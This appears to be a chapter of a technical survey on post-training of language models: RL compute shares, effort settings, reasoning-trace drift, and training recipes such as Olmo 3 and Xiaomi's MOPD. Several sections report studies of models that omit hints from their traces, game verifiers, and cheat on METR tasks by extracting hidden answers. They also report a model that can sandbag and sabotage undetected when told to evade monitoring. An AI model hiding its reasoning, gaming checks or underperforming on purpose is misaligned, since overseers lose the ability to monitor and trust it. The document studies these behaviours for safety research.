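Few developers disclose how they divide their training budget. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) lists 2.664 million GPU-hours for pre-training and only 5,000 for post-training, or 0.2% as much. The total excludes the training of the R1 series models that supplied reasoning data for post-training. Khatri and colleagues put the reinforcement learning for R1-Zero at 100,000 GPU-hours, or 3.75% of the pre-training. They also cite roughly tenfold increases in reinforcement learning compute from OpenAI's o1 to o3 and from Grok 3 to Grok 4.

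DeepSeek increased the share again for its next major reasoning model, described in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025). A technical blog post about the model, *DeepSeek V3.2*, puts the share at more than 10% of pre-training computation. The highest disclosed shares come from Cursor, which makes a code editor and its own coding models. *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026) reports that Cursor used 20 times as much reinforcement learning as for the previous version, on the same pre-trained model, and spent more computation on post-training than on pre-training. For a later model, *Introducing Composer 2.5* reports that 85% of computation went into "additional training and RL".

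| Model | Disclosed amount |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | Post-training at 0.2% of pre-training |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning at 3.75% of pre-training |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Reinforcement learning at more than 10% of pre-training |
| Composer 1.5 | Post-training above 100% of pre-training |
| Composer 2.5 | 85% of all computation in additional training and reinforcement learning |

These figures do not all measure the same thing. Composer 2.5 starts from Kimi K2.5, a model that Moonshot released with its weights, and "additional training" can include more next-token prediction. Rush's *A technical report on Composer 2* describes that earlier model's training as continued pre-training on a mixture with a lot of code, followed by reinforcement learning. A company that starts from another developer's weights can put its whole budget into the later stages, so its share is weak evidence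 of what a developer starting from nothing should do. GPU-hours are also an imperfect measure of work done, because writing text usually leaves more of a chip's capacity idle than pre-training does. In a typical run by Khatri and colleagues, 64 of the 80 GPUs wrote responses and only 16 updated the weights.

Pre-training can matter just as much when that share grows. Rush reports that lowering the pre-training loss improved the model's performance after reinforcement learning, as it did in the chess study.

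The computation in a final run also excludes the experiments that come before it. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, used the stock-market filings of two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, to compare the computation in their final runs with their total spending on research and development. MiniMax's figures fitted the idea that companies that can copy the leaders need fewer experiments, but Z.ai's did not. Epoch AI considers three companies too few to settle the question.

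### Reinforcement learning before pre-training ends

Developers normally start reinforcement learning after pre-training, but a model might be able to learn from its own answers much earlier. *RL Excursions During Pre-Training* (2026) tested this by pre-training a 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens, a fifth of them mathematics, and saving checkpoints. The researchers trained from each checkpoint in three separate ways: reinforcement learning, supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions, and fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning.

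After only 4 billion tokens, reinforcement learning raised accuracy on GSM8K, the grade-school problems, from about 2% to about 18%. From 10 billion tokens on, it beat supervised fine-tuning with one attempt per problem and matched the combination of both, even though its post-training included no worked solutions. On the harder MATH problems, reinforcement learning added 5 to 10 points but always scored below the other two methods.

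The results before 10 billion tokens are fragile. Some runs improved a great deal and others not at all, depending only on the random seed, and the researchers reported the best of four runs. The reward during training looked nearly the same in good and bad runs, so a developer watching only the reward would not have noticed the failure.

The order of stages also affected coverage. Reinforcement learning straight from a checkpoint raised both pass@1 and pass@32 on GSM8K. When the model was first fine-tuned on solutions to the same questions, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but slightly lowered pass@32. Some of the sharpening in other studies may depend on what the model learned just before reinforcement learning. However, this study used a small model and easy problems, with at most 32 attempts at each.

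The study also examined how to use a fixed amount of computation within reinforcement learning. The model learned more from each question with 64 responses than with 5, but 5 responses gave more improvement per unit of computation early on. Both usually reached about the same final score. Khatri and colleagues likewise found little difference between 8 and 32 responses per question when they kept the total number of responses per batch constant.

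### One model with several effort settings

The rest of the compute budget goes to test-time computation, and users now control some of it. Developers first sold reasoning as a separate model. *A Technical Tour of the DeepSeek Models from V3 to V3.2* gives R1 as an example of these dedicated reasoning models and contrasts them with hybrid models, which can answer with or without a long reasoning trace. Developers can make a hybrid by fine-tuning one model on both kinds of response, with a marker in the prompt for the kind they want. The marker changes the probabilities of the tokens that follow it without changing the weights.

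Effort settings extend this from two modes to several. If e is the setting, the policy becomes π(y | x, e), and a developer can train it with a different charge for length at each setting:

reward = v(x, y) − λₑ · (length of y)

Suppose a correct answer scores 1, and a trace of 1,000 tokens is right 70% of the time while one of 8,000 tokens is right 90% of the time. With a penalty of 0.05 per thousand tokens, the average reward is 0.65 for the short trace and 0.50 for the long one. With a penalty of 0.01, the averages are 0.69 and 0.82. One network can learn both habits because the prompt includes e. On an easy question, where the short trace is already right nearly every time, it gets the higher reward even with the low penalty. Cursor trained Composer 1.5 to think little on easy problems and much more on hard ones, though Cursor does not give the formula.

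Other penalties apply only near a limit. Khatri and colleagues tested one that adds the following to the reward of a correct response, with a limit L_max of 14,000 tokens and a margin L_cache of 2,000:

clip((L_max − |y|) / L_cache − 1, −1, 0)

The penalty is zero up to 12,000 tokens, −0.5 at 13,000, and −1 at 14,000, where it cancels the reward of 1 for a correct answer. A wrong answer scores −1, so a correct answer at the 14,000-token limit still scores higher than a wrong one.

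ScaleRL instead interrupts the model's reasoning. At a random point between 10,000 and 12,000 tokens, the program inserts a sentence saying that time is up, closes the trace and lets the model write its answer. The random timing teaches the model to answer from an unfinished trace, so the same method can limit how many tokens the model spends reasoning about a user's question. Replacing interruptions with the length penalty did not improve ScaleRL.

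By July 2026, such settings were standard. *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs* (Raschka, 2026) describes OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family as three model sizes with five or six effort settings each. The Ultra setting uses about as much effort as Max, the one below it, but finishes sooner because it divides the work among four subagents. The name "GPT-5.6" alone therefore doesn't identify the model size or the effort setting. DeepSeek had offered a similar choice as two separate models. DeepSeek (2025) presented V3.2 as a balance between reasoning and length, and V3.2-Speciale as a version that uses more tokens, meant for the hardest problems.

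### When longer traces help, and when they hurt

Allowing longer reasoning raised the ceiling from 0.610 to 0.645 in experiments by Khatri and colleagues. Finished models often gain a similar amount from higher effort settings. On the harder tasks in Cursor's own coding benchmark, GPT-5.5 scored 59.2% at medium effort and 64.3% at xhigh effort. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 61.6% at xhigh and 64.8% at its maximum setting.

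Longer traces can also do harm, a problem known as overthinking. Suppose that each further round of checking turns a wrong answer into a right one with probability b, and a right answer into a wrong one with probability a. If the model is right with probability s before the round, it is right afterwards with probability

s(1 − a) + (1 − s)b

Another round improves accuracy only if s is below b / (a + b). With a = 0.05 and b = 0.10, the limit is 0.67. If the model gets a question right 30% of the time, one more round raises its accuracy to 35.5%, but if it gets the question right 90% of the time, its accuracy falls to 86.5%. In this example, extra reasoning helps on hard questions, stops helping near the limit and hurts on easy ones. The probabilities are invented, but the revision model of Snell and colleagues did change many of its correct answers to incorrect ones.

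Long traces cause a different problem during training. The program cuts off any response that reaches the length limit before it ends, and the model usually gets no credit for what it worked out. Khatri and colleagues found that runs with a batch size of 768 typically became unstable once 10% to 15% of responses were cut off, and did not recover without help. Larger models exceeded the limit less often. An increase in response length is therefore useful evidence of more reasoning only if the model still finishes its responses.

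### Does the cost of answering limit progress?

The philosopher Toby Ord argues that this kind of progress has a cost that earlier progress did not. When reinforcement learning made up only 1% of training computation, a company could use ten times as much of it and add only 9% to the cost of training. But if the model improves mainly by writing much longer traces, every answer costs more for as long as people use the model.

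Suppose a company spends equal amounts on training and answering, and reinforcement learning accounts for 1% of its training spending. Increasing reinforcement learning tenfold raises the company's total costs by 4.5%, while making reasoning traces ten times as long multiplies them by 5.5. Increasing reinforcement learning adds little to costs only while it is a small share of training. Once it takes half of the training budget, as it may at companies like Cursor, another tenfold increase multiplies training costs by 5.5.

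In a reply, Epoch AI agrees that the cost of answering is worth watching but disputes that it is a lasting burden. The price of reaching a given level of performance falls quickly, as developers find better methods and train smaller models to do what larger ones did. Epoch AI also considers the public data on how reinforcement learning scales too limited to support Ord's conclusion.

Ord and Epoch AI are partly discussing different prices. Ord is concerned with the cost of the best available performance, and Epoch AI with the cost of matching performance that has already been reached. As an example of the second, Cursor reports that its model Composer 2.5 scored 63.2% on the company's own harder tasks, within two points of Opus 4.7 at maximum effort, at a fraction of the cost. This doesn't show that the next advance will be affordable when it first appears, which is what matters for Ord's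 argument. But if prices fall fast enough, an expensive advance will come into wide use within months. I know of no public data that separate how much of recent progress came from better weights and how much from longer answers.

### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

A model's score depends on the software around it as well as on its weights and how much it reasons. In September 2026, ARC Prize tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games in which a player must work out the rules and the goal by acting. Its report, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, gives results under two harnesses, the programs that pass the model each state of the game and return its moves. With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations.

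| Effort setting | Standard harness | Cost | Provider Adapter | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Xhigh | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
| Max | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

Under the Standard harness, reasoning effort made a large difference, although low effort did worse than none. Under the Provider Adapter, effort hardly mattered, and the model did better with no extra reasoning than at maximum effort under the Standard harness. Effort probably helps more when a model loses its reasoning after every request, because it then has to reconstruct the rules from its notes.

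Running the model at higher effort also often cost less. In a game with many moves, a model that thinks longer before each move may need fewer of them, so the cost of one response doesn't reliably indicate the cost of the whole task. On the games that Astra solved with both harnesses at the same setting, it used 49% fewer tokens with the Provider Adapter. This partly supports Epoch AI's side of the argument, since better software lowered the cost without changing the weights.

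The weights were the same throughout the table, so the scores of 62.7% and 99.9% both depend on more than the weights. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models from different companies under the same conditions, and the Provider Adapter to measure what a model can do with its developer's own tools.

Comparing scores from different harnesses is misleading. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. Astra's best score with that harness was 62.7%, still about eight times Sol's.

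## What outcome rewards leave open: reasoning traces and imperfect verifiers, 2025 to 2026

ARC Prize's games record whether the model won, regardless of the reasoning behind its moves. Most rewards in RLVR likewise depend only on the final answer or the finished code, so they don't determine how the model reasons. A response can also pass the check without solving the task.

### Many traces, one reward

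As with majority voting, the probability of an answer is a sum over all the traces that could lead to it. Nobody can compute this sum exactly. With GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰¹ possible traces of 1,000 tokens.

In the policy gradient, each trace counts in proportion to how often the model already writes it and then gives the right answer. Whether a person could follow the trace makes no difference. Suppose that two models answer 17 × 24 with three kinds of trace:

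| Kind of trace | Chance that 408 follows | Share in model 1 | Share in model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary working | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| Private shorthand | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| Unrelated remarks | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Chance of a right answer | | 0.865 | 0.865 |

The reward discourages unrelated remarks but scores the two models equally. A KL penalty would distinguish between them, because the optimal policy under that penalty keeps the reference model's ratio of ordinary working to shorthand. Many developers have dropped the penalty for mathematics, so the starting model and chance determine which style the trained model uses. R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese in its traces, which showed that a reward for correct answers does little to keep them readable.

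### Language drift

In October 2026, Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, tried to prove when a model's traces can move away from human language. They define the language drift of a model π as

LD(π) = the average over prompts x of KL(P(· | x) ‖ π(· | x))

where P is the distribution of traces and answers that people would write. P is unknown, but the proofs need only assume that it exists and gives every possible text some probability. Because this is a forward KL divergence, drift is large when the model almost never writes things that people do write.

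The definitions reduce each kind of training to one property. An SFT checkpoint family is a sequence of models whose cross-entropy on the distribution of examples never rises from one checkpoint to the next. In an RLVR checkpoint family, the average reward never falls. These definitions don't specify the training algorithm, so they also include sequences of models that no real training run would produce.

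The first theorem is that drift in an RLVR family has no upper limit. The proof uses a policy that always writes the trace people would be least likely to write, followed by the answer most likely to be correct. Mixing more and more of this policy into the starting model never lowers the reward, but the probability of every other trace approaches zero and the drift approaches infinity.

The second theorem shows that an SFT family does have a limit. Its cross-entropy can't rise above the starting value, so the model must keep giving some probability to whatever the examples contain. But the limit may be too high to matter, because it grows with the largest ratio, over all possible texts, between a text's probability in human language and its probability in the examples. If each token of a 1,000-token text is 26% more likely in one than in the other, the ratio for that text is about 10¹⁰⁰.

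According to the third theorem, for any limit on drift, some looser limit allows a higher reward. Sullivan and Koller take this to suggest that developers can't make traces easier to monitor without harming performance. The proof doesn't support such a strong conclusion, because their definition of drift includes the answers as well as the traces. Suppose that people get 17 × 24 right 90% of the time, and that a model writes exactly the traces people write, so every trace is readable. If the model is wrong once in 100 attempts, its answers alone contribute 0.14 to the drift. If it is wrong once in a million, they contribute 1.06, and this contribution grows without limit as the error rate approaches zero.

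Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that the theorem does not require the traces to change. They argue that human-like traces lead to wrong answers on problems people usually fail, so a model that kept those traces but answered correctly would be using the words in new senses. But a model could also write the rare correct human solution more often, which would count as drift without making the reasoning harder to follow.

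Their definition of RLVR also leaves out the KL penalty. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) includes it in the standard objective, partly to keep the model's language fluent. With a reward of 0 or 1, the model that maximises the penalised objective can't reduce any response's probability by more than a factor of e^(1/β), so its drift exceeds the reference model's by at most 1/β. This bound is 10 at β = 0.1, but 1,000 at β = 0.001, the value DeepSeek used for R1-Zero.

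### Measuring drift in small models

The theorems show what the rewards allow, and Sullivan and Koller ran experiments to see what happens in practice. They trained three small base models on the grade-school math problems in GSM8K, using either supervised fine-tuning or DAPO, a variant of GRPO, with five random seeds for each. Then they cut every trace at ten points and asked three other small models to guess the final answer from the partial trace, without the question. A guess counted if it matched the trained model's answer, even if that answer was wrong.

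The last column of the table gives the area between the two curves of successful guesses. A negative number means the traces from reinforcement learning were harder to follow.

| Base model | Accuracy after SFT | Accuracy after RLVR | Difference in legibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 32% | 23% | −0.24 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 24% | 12% | −0.17 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 63% | 79% | +0.02 |

The differences were nearly the same when the checkpoints compared had similar accuracy. Llama and Gemma models trained with different seeds also had more trouble following each other's traces after reinforcement learning than after fine-tuning, which suggests that separate runs drifted in different directions.

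Sullivan and Koller attribute the pattern to how much new behaviour each model had to learn. The Qwen base model already gave a correct answer about 61% of the time but often went on to invent further questions, so about two-thirds of its improvement came from learning to stop. Llama and Gemma had to learn more, and Sullivan and Koller infer that new behaviour brings new language. But the Llama model already answered about 8% of the problems correctly in one attempt before training, and raising that to 23% would count as sharpening in the studies that compare pass@k. In one of their examples, a model with 1 billion parameters confuses the cost of a dog with the cost of grooming it, which may simply be a mistake.

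Earlier work provides better evidence that drift affects large models. Reasoning traces from leading models sometimes contain passages that people can't read, and removing those passages considerably lowered performance, so they were apparently useful.

It remains unclear how much preventing language drift hurts performance. In DeepSeek's test, rewarding consistent language made the model slightly worse at coding. By contrast, *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) cites a small model whose language consistency fell to zero when only accuracy was rewarded. Its consistency recovered, with no loss of accuracy, once consistency was rewarded too.

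### Do traces state what caused the answer?

A readable trace can still omit what decided the answer. In 2025, Anthropic researchers tested how often this happens by adding six kinds of hint to multiple-choice questions, including a professor's supposed opinion and an answer key hidden in the question's metadata. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its trace acknowledged the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's trace did so in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek-R1's in 39%, according to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026). Reinforcement learning on outcomes raised these rates only modestly before the improvement levelled off.

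Young repeated the experiment with 12 reasoning models with public weights. He asked 498 questions with and without hints that pointed to a wrong answer, and found 10,276 cases in which a model switched to the hinted answer. The share of traces that acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and was only weakly related to the number of parameters. Models acknowledged the hint 79.4% of the time when it was an answer obtained through unauthorised access, but only 35.5% of the time when it was a claim that they had given the same answer before.

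These percentages depend heavily on the method. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in this study, nearly twice Anthropic's figure. Young suggests that his more explicit hints and broader definition of acknowledgement contributed to the difference. The overall rate on the same cases was 69.7% with one classifier and 82.6% with another. The ranking of models within a study is therefore more informative than any single rate.

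An unmentioned hint may also matter less than it seems. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a trace can be faithful without mentioning the hint. METR, which evaluates AI models, asked instead whether traces contain enough information to detect what a model is doing. In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), its researchers reproduced Anthropic's result for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then pointed out that the hints they had copied were so simple that a model could use them without writing anything down.

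METR therefore wrote 131 clues of varying difficulty, some of which required doing a calculation or solving a riddle. It paired them with mathematics problems that the model had failed in all ten attempts, so a right answer meant that the model had used the clue. METR then examined 21,272 responses in which the clue was too complex to use without a reasoning trace. In only three of them did the trace plausibly neither mention the clue nor show the main steps of working it out. This fits the theory of what written steps add, since a model that needs the steps has to write them down.

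The researchers also gave OpenAI's o3 the problems and traces, but not the clues, and had it judge whether the model had used a clue. It caught 99.3% of the cases and cleared 96.2% of the honest solutions. If one response in 1,000 involved misconduct, there would still be about 38 false alarms for each real case. METR also used an unnatural prompt to make the models rely on the clues, and the models had little practice at hiding their reasoning.

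### Readability under more reinforcement learning

Developers want to read traces partly to catch a model that intends to misbehave. Monitorability is how well an observer can identify particular aspects of a model's actions. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) warned that the monitorability of traces might be fragile and recommended that developers consider how their decisions affect it.

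Early measurements of how well models can control their reasoning traces were encouraging. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* presented a test of controllability, the ability to follow instructions about one's own trace, such as avoiding a certain word. A model that can't do this would presumably also struggle to hide a plan. Success rates across more than 13 models ranged from 0.1% to 36.1%, with most below 10%, according to The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning*. RLVR lowered controllability by more than a factor of ten during training.

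By September, the trend at OpenAI had reversed. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra states that the model is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It has more control over its reasoning traces and is less likely to include incriminating information in them. When testers instructed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform, and sometimes carry out sabotage tasks, without being detected. OpenAI found no sign that the model hides messages inside ordinary-looking text.

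Reinforcement learning may not be the main cause. Astra uses a looped transformer, which runs some of its layers repeatedly, so it can do more sequential computation before it writes a token. Several safety experts told Fortune (2026) that they worried less about Astra's own traces than about the precedent, since other companies might take the technique further.

In November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reported that better pre-training and some changes of architecture improve what a model can do without a trace, and that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase its control over the trace. The result for reinforcement learning can be consistent with the finding from March, despite the apparent conflict, because the term covers many tasks and rewards, and rewarding only correct answers does not train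 a model to follow instructions about its trace. OpenAI calls both measures imperfect proxies, but expects monitoring through traces to become harder as models become more intelligent.

### Passing the check without solving the task

Reward hacking means exploiting a gap between a verifier's test and the actual task. It is the counterpart of over-optimising a reward model in RLHF. Exact checks are harder to exploit but can still have gaps. In one experiment, Clay and colleagues rewarded any response that contained a particular film quotation. A model could have kept generating text until the quotation appeared, so they added a penalty for length.

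A faulty verifier does the most harm on hard problems, which are also the ones that might teach a model something new. Suppose that a model tries an exploit in 1% of its attempts, that the exploit always passes, and that the other attempts are honest. If half of the honest attempts pass, exploits make up 2% of all passing responses. If only one honest attempt in 10,000 passes, they make up 99%, and almost all of the reward goes to cheating.

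In Anthropic's 2025 study, models learned through reinforcement learning to use the hints more often because this earned reward. According to Young, their traces acknowledged the hints less than 2% of the time, so anyone reading the traces would have missed nearly all of the cheating. Because the researchers created this situation on purpose, the result doesn't show how often it arises in commercial training. METR's objection about simple hints may also apply, since a model has little need to write about a hint it can use immediately.

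Cheating also makes a finished model hard to measure. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to estimate the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of software task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that a model completes half the time. METR counted it as cheating if the model exploited bugs in the test environment or used a forbidden strategy. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested in the same set-up, and the estimate depended on how it treated those attempts:

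| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | – |

METR does not consider any of these figures robust. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate, and The Decoder notes that only five of the 228 tasks take 16 hours or longer. The evaluation also can't show that RLVR caused the cheating. It tested a finished model, and METR believes the prompts and task wording can influence how often a model cheats.

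### Better verifiers and monitors

Some researchers and developers argue for solving these problems with better checks rather than abandoning outcome rewards. One improvement is to give partial credit. Clay and colleagues had a language model award credit for any of five valid steps towards the solution of a single AIME problem. They conclude that a sufficiently detailed and correct reward can teach a model behaviour it almost never produced before. Such a reward also encourages genuine attempts that fail at the end, which could make an exploit less dominant. But they designed this reward for one problem, and when DeepSeek tried a process reward model at scale, the policy learned to exploit it.

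Another approach is to monitor the traces without using them in the reward. If a developer penalises a model whenever its trace reveals cheating, the model can avoid the penalty either by not cheating or by not writing about it. METR saw the discovery of GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating as a reassuring sign about OpenAI's ability to detect serious misalignment. It credited OpenAI for not training against the trace, for monitoring the model's use inside the company and for sharing what it found.

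Developers might also train for monitorability directly. In December 2026, Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, described an extra stage of post-training that rewards traces for being informative about the model's own output. The measure is mutual information, which for a trace z and output a is the average of

log [p(a | x, z) / p(a | x)]

The mutual information between a trace and the output is high when reading the trace makes the output much easier to predict. Rewarding it requires no monitor, so the model isn't learning to satisfy one. The method improved monitorability in all three models tested, whose traces had become less monitorable, including one trained against a monitor. The reward does not require plain language, since a private code could be just as informative to a reader who knew it. The improvement in monitoring is therefore more important evidence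 than the rise in mutual information.

OpenAI's results for Astra support the case for better checks. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI attributes Astra's better alignment partly to changes in grading during reinforcement learning. But Astra is also harder to monitor, so some misbehaviour may have gone unnoticed. METR had warned in June that a sharp fall in visible misbehaviour could mean that models had learned to avoid detection, and that ruling this out would require deep access to a developer's internal systems.

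## Specialist teachers and merged models: the training recipes of 2026

Few developers give outsiders deep access to their systems, and many do not publish a full account of how they trained a model. But the Allen Institute for AI released the data, code and intermediate weights from every stage of training Olmo 3. Olmo 3 follows the order of stages that had become usual by 2025, while several of the large open-weight models of 2026 combine separately trained specialists.

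### Olmo 3, stage by stage

Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, describe models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. The larger reasoning model, Olmo 3.1 Think, went through six stages:

| Stage | Amount of data | Main contents |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 5.5 trillion tokens | 76% web pages, 14% scientific PDFs, 7% code |
| Mid-training | 100 billion tokens in each of two runs | Web pages, mathematics, code and quiz questions, with 8% reasoning traces and 6% instructions |
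| Long-context extension | 100 billion tokens | One-third long documents, two-thirds mid-training data |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 2.25 million examples | Prompts with reasoning traces and answers |
| Direct preference optimisation | 200,000 pairs | A better and a worse response to each prompt |
| Reinforcement learning | About 105,000 prompts | Mathematics and precise instructions (29% each), code (22%), chat (20%) |

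For pre-training, the developers started with 252.6 billion web documents and kept 9.7 billion after filtering and removing duplicates. They chose the data mixture by training many small models, with 30 million parameters each, on different mixtures and using the results to predict which mixture would work best. They also repeated the best pages up to seven times.

They ran mid-training twice with different random seeds and averaged the weights of the two models. The averaged model scored 69.7 on a group of mathematics tests, compared with 66.8 and 65.4 for the separate runs. The next stage extended the maximum text length from 8,192 to 65,536 tokens but lowered the mathematics score to 61.4.

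Other developers' models generated much of the later training data. QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 produced most of the reasoning traces for fine-tuning, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o4-mini produced some of those used in mid-training. Anyone can read these traces, but nobody outside the companies that developed these models can link them to the models' own training data.

When Ettinger and colleagues fine-tuned the model further on traces from Qwen3 32B, it got worse. They then paired traces from the 32B model with worse ones from the much smaller Qwen3 0.6B, and trained the model on these pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO). This raised its score on AIME 2025 from 66.2 to 70.7. The DPO loss depends on the contrast between two responses, so a preferred response can be useful even if the model would gain nothing by copying it.

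| Test | After SFT | After DPO | After 750 steps of RL | After 2,300 steps of RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 66.2 | 70.7 | 72.5 | 78.1 |
| LiveCodeBench | 75.8 | 81.9 | 83.5 | 83.3 |
| IFBench (precise instructions) | 37.0 | 34.4 | 47.6 | 68.1 |
| PopQA (factual questions) | 33.1 | 37.0 | 31.9 | 30.9 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (chat) | 69.1 | 78.6 | 74.2 | 69.1 |

The reinforcement learning used GRPO without a KL penalty or division by the standard deviation. The gain on IFBench is the largest, but the training prompts included constraints from that benchmark's own training set. The developers stopped at 2,300 steps because they ran out of computation, although performance had not fully levelled off.

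Training up to the 750-step version took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 GPUs, including 47 days for the base model. At $2 per GPU-hour, that comes to $2.75 million. The longer run took another 21 days on 224 GPUs, which added about 8% to the GPU-hours. Because the checkpoints and the pre-training data are public, outside researchers can sample the model before and after a long run, a comparison needed in the dispute over sharpening and discovery. The reasoning traces in mid-training would complicate the result, since the base model had already seen more than three million examples of reasoning.

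### Mid-training in current models

Developers agree more on the purpose of mid-training than on its size. Each mid-training run for Olmo 3 used about 2% of the model's training tokens. Xiaomi used 4 trillion of 27 trillion tokens, or 15%, to mid-train MiMo-V2-Flash, which has 309 billion parameters, 15 billion of them active for each token. According to Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), the data for this phase contained more code than the data for the first phase and included about 5% synthetic reasoning data.

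JetBrains, which makes programming tools, treats mid-training as part of pre-training. *Mellum 2 Technical Report* (Kojic, Bondyrev and colleagues, 2026) describes three phases totalling 10.65 trillion tokens. The share of code rises from 23% to 42% and then 59%, while web text falls from 70% to 23%. The learning rate falls during the last phase, which has 16% of the tokens. The raw code appears once in each phase. JetBrains then used only supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics and code to make one model that answers directly and another that reasons first.

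Data for one skill can crowd out another. Ettinger and colleagues tested this by giving Olmo 3 two lopsided mid-training mixtures:

| Mid-training mixture | Mathematics | Code | Question answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mathematics, code or reasoning traces | 27.5 | 11.9 | 72.5 |
| No question-answering or instruction data | 60.8 | 35.6 | 65.9 |
| Final mixture | 57.3 | 31.2 | 73.1 |

The final mixture scored a few points lower in mathematics and code but no lower in question answering, so a balanced mixture can avoid most of the conflict.

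### Why skills trade off in one run

The same problem arises in reinforcement learning. Lambert and Timbers (2026) write in *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* that when one run mixes mathematics, code and agent tasks, improving the model on some eventually makes it worse at others. Xiaomi calls this the "see-saw" effect.

The conflict between skills such as mathematics and booking a flight arises because both depend on the same weights. The objective itself doesn't require it. The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty applies to each prompt separately, so a model could in principle have the best distribution for both tasks.

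Suppose only two weights matter. The direction that improves mathematics fastest is (1, 0), and the one that improves agent tasks fastest is (−0.6, 0.8). For small steps, the change in a skill is roughly the part of the step that points in that skill's direction. One unit of training on mathematics alone raises mathematics by 1 and lowers agent tasks by 0.6. Adding one unit for each skill gives a combined step of (0.4, 0.8), which raises both by only 0.4. If the mathematics step is three times as large, perhaps because more of its questions give a useful signal, the combined step is (2.4, 0.8), which raises mathematics by 2.4 but lowers agent tasks by 0.8.

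Skills do not always conflict. Olmo 3 improved at mathematics and following instructions in the same run, although its chat score fell. Xiaomi reports that large-scale training on programming tasks also improved its model's mathematics and general reasoning. In the two-weight example, such a gain would mean the directions were less than 90 degrees apart.

Developers can avoid the conflict during reinforcement learning by training a separate copy of the model for each domain. Different teams can then work in parallel, each with its own rewards, which Lambert and Timbers think is part of the appeal. But users want one model, so developers still have to combine the copies.

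The cheapest way is to merge the weights. If θ₀ is the shared starting point and θₖ the weights of specialist k, the merged model is

θ = θ₀ + Σ λₖ (θₖ − θ₀)

where the coefficients λₖ set how much of each specialist's change to include. With one specialist at (1, 0), another at (−0.6, 0.8) and both coefficients at 0.5, each skill rises by only 0.2. Merging has therefore not removed the conflict between the weights. A network with billions of weights may have other settings that reproduce both specialists' behaviour, and finding them takes further training.

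### Multi-teacher on-policy distillation

Xiaomi's answer was multi-teacher on-policy distillation (MOPD), which trains one student on its own responses to match the specialists' token probabilities. It has five steps:

1. Fine-tune the base model on general examples. The result is the student.
2. Train a specialist teacher for each domain, usually by reinforcement learning from the same fine-tuned model, then freeze its weights.
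3. Draw a prompt and have the student write a response.
4. Run the teacher for that prompt's domain over the response, to get the probability it would have given to each token.
5. Make a token more likely if the teacher gives it a higher probability than the student does, and less likely if the teacher gives it a lower one.

The advantage of the token yₜ is

Aₜ = log π_teacher(yₜ | x, y₍<t₎) − log π_student(yₜ | x, y₍<t₎)

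where y₍<t₎ is the response up to that token. Averaged over the tokens that the student might write at that position, this is minus the reverse KL divergence from student to teacher. The target distribution is now that of another network, which changes with the domain of the prompt.

Response C in the toy model is "17 × 20 = 340; 17 × 4 = 58; 340 + 58 = 398". GRPO gives all its tokens the same negative advantage. If the student gives "340" a probability of 0.90 and "58" a probability of 0.60, while the teacher gives them 0.95 and 0.02, the two tokens' advantages are +0.05 and −3.40. Once "58" is written, both models would probably go on to write "398", so that token's advantage is close to zero. The correction falls on the step with the error, although nobody labelled the steps.

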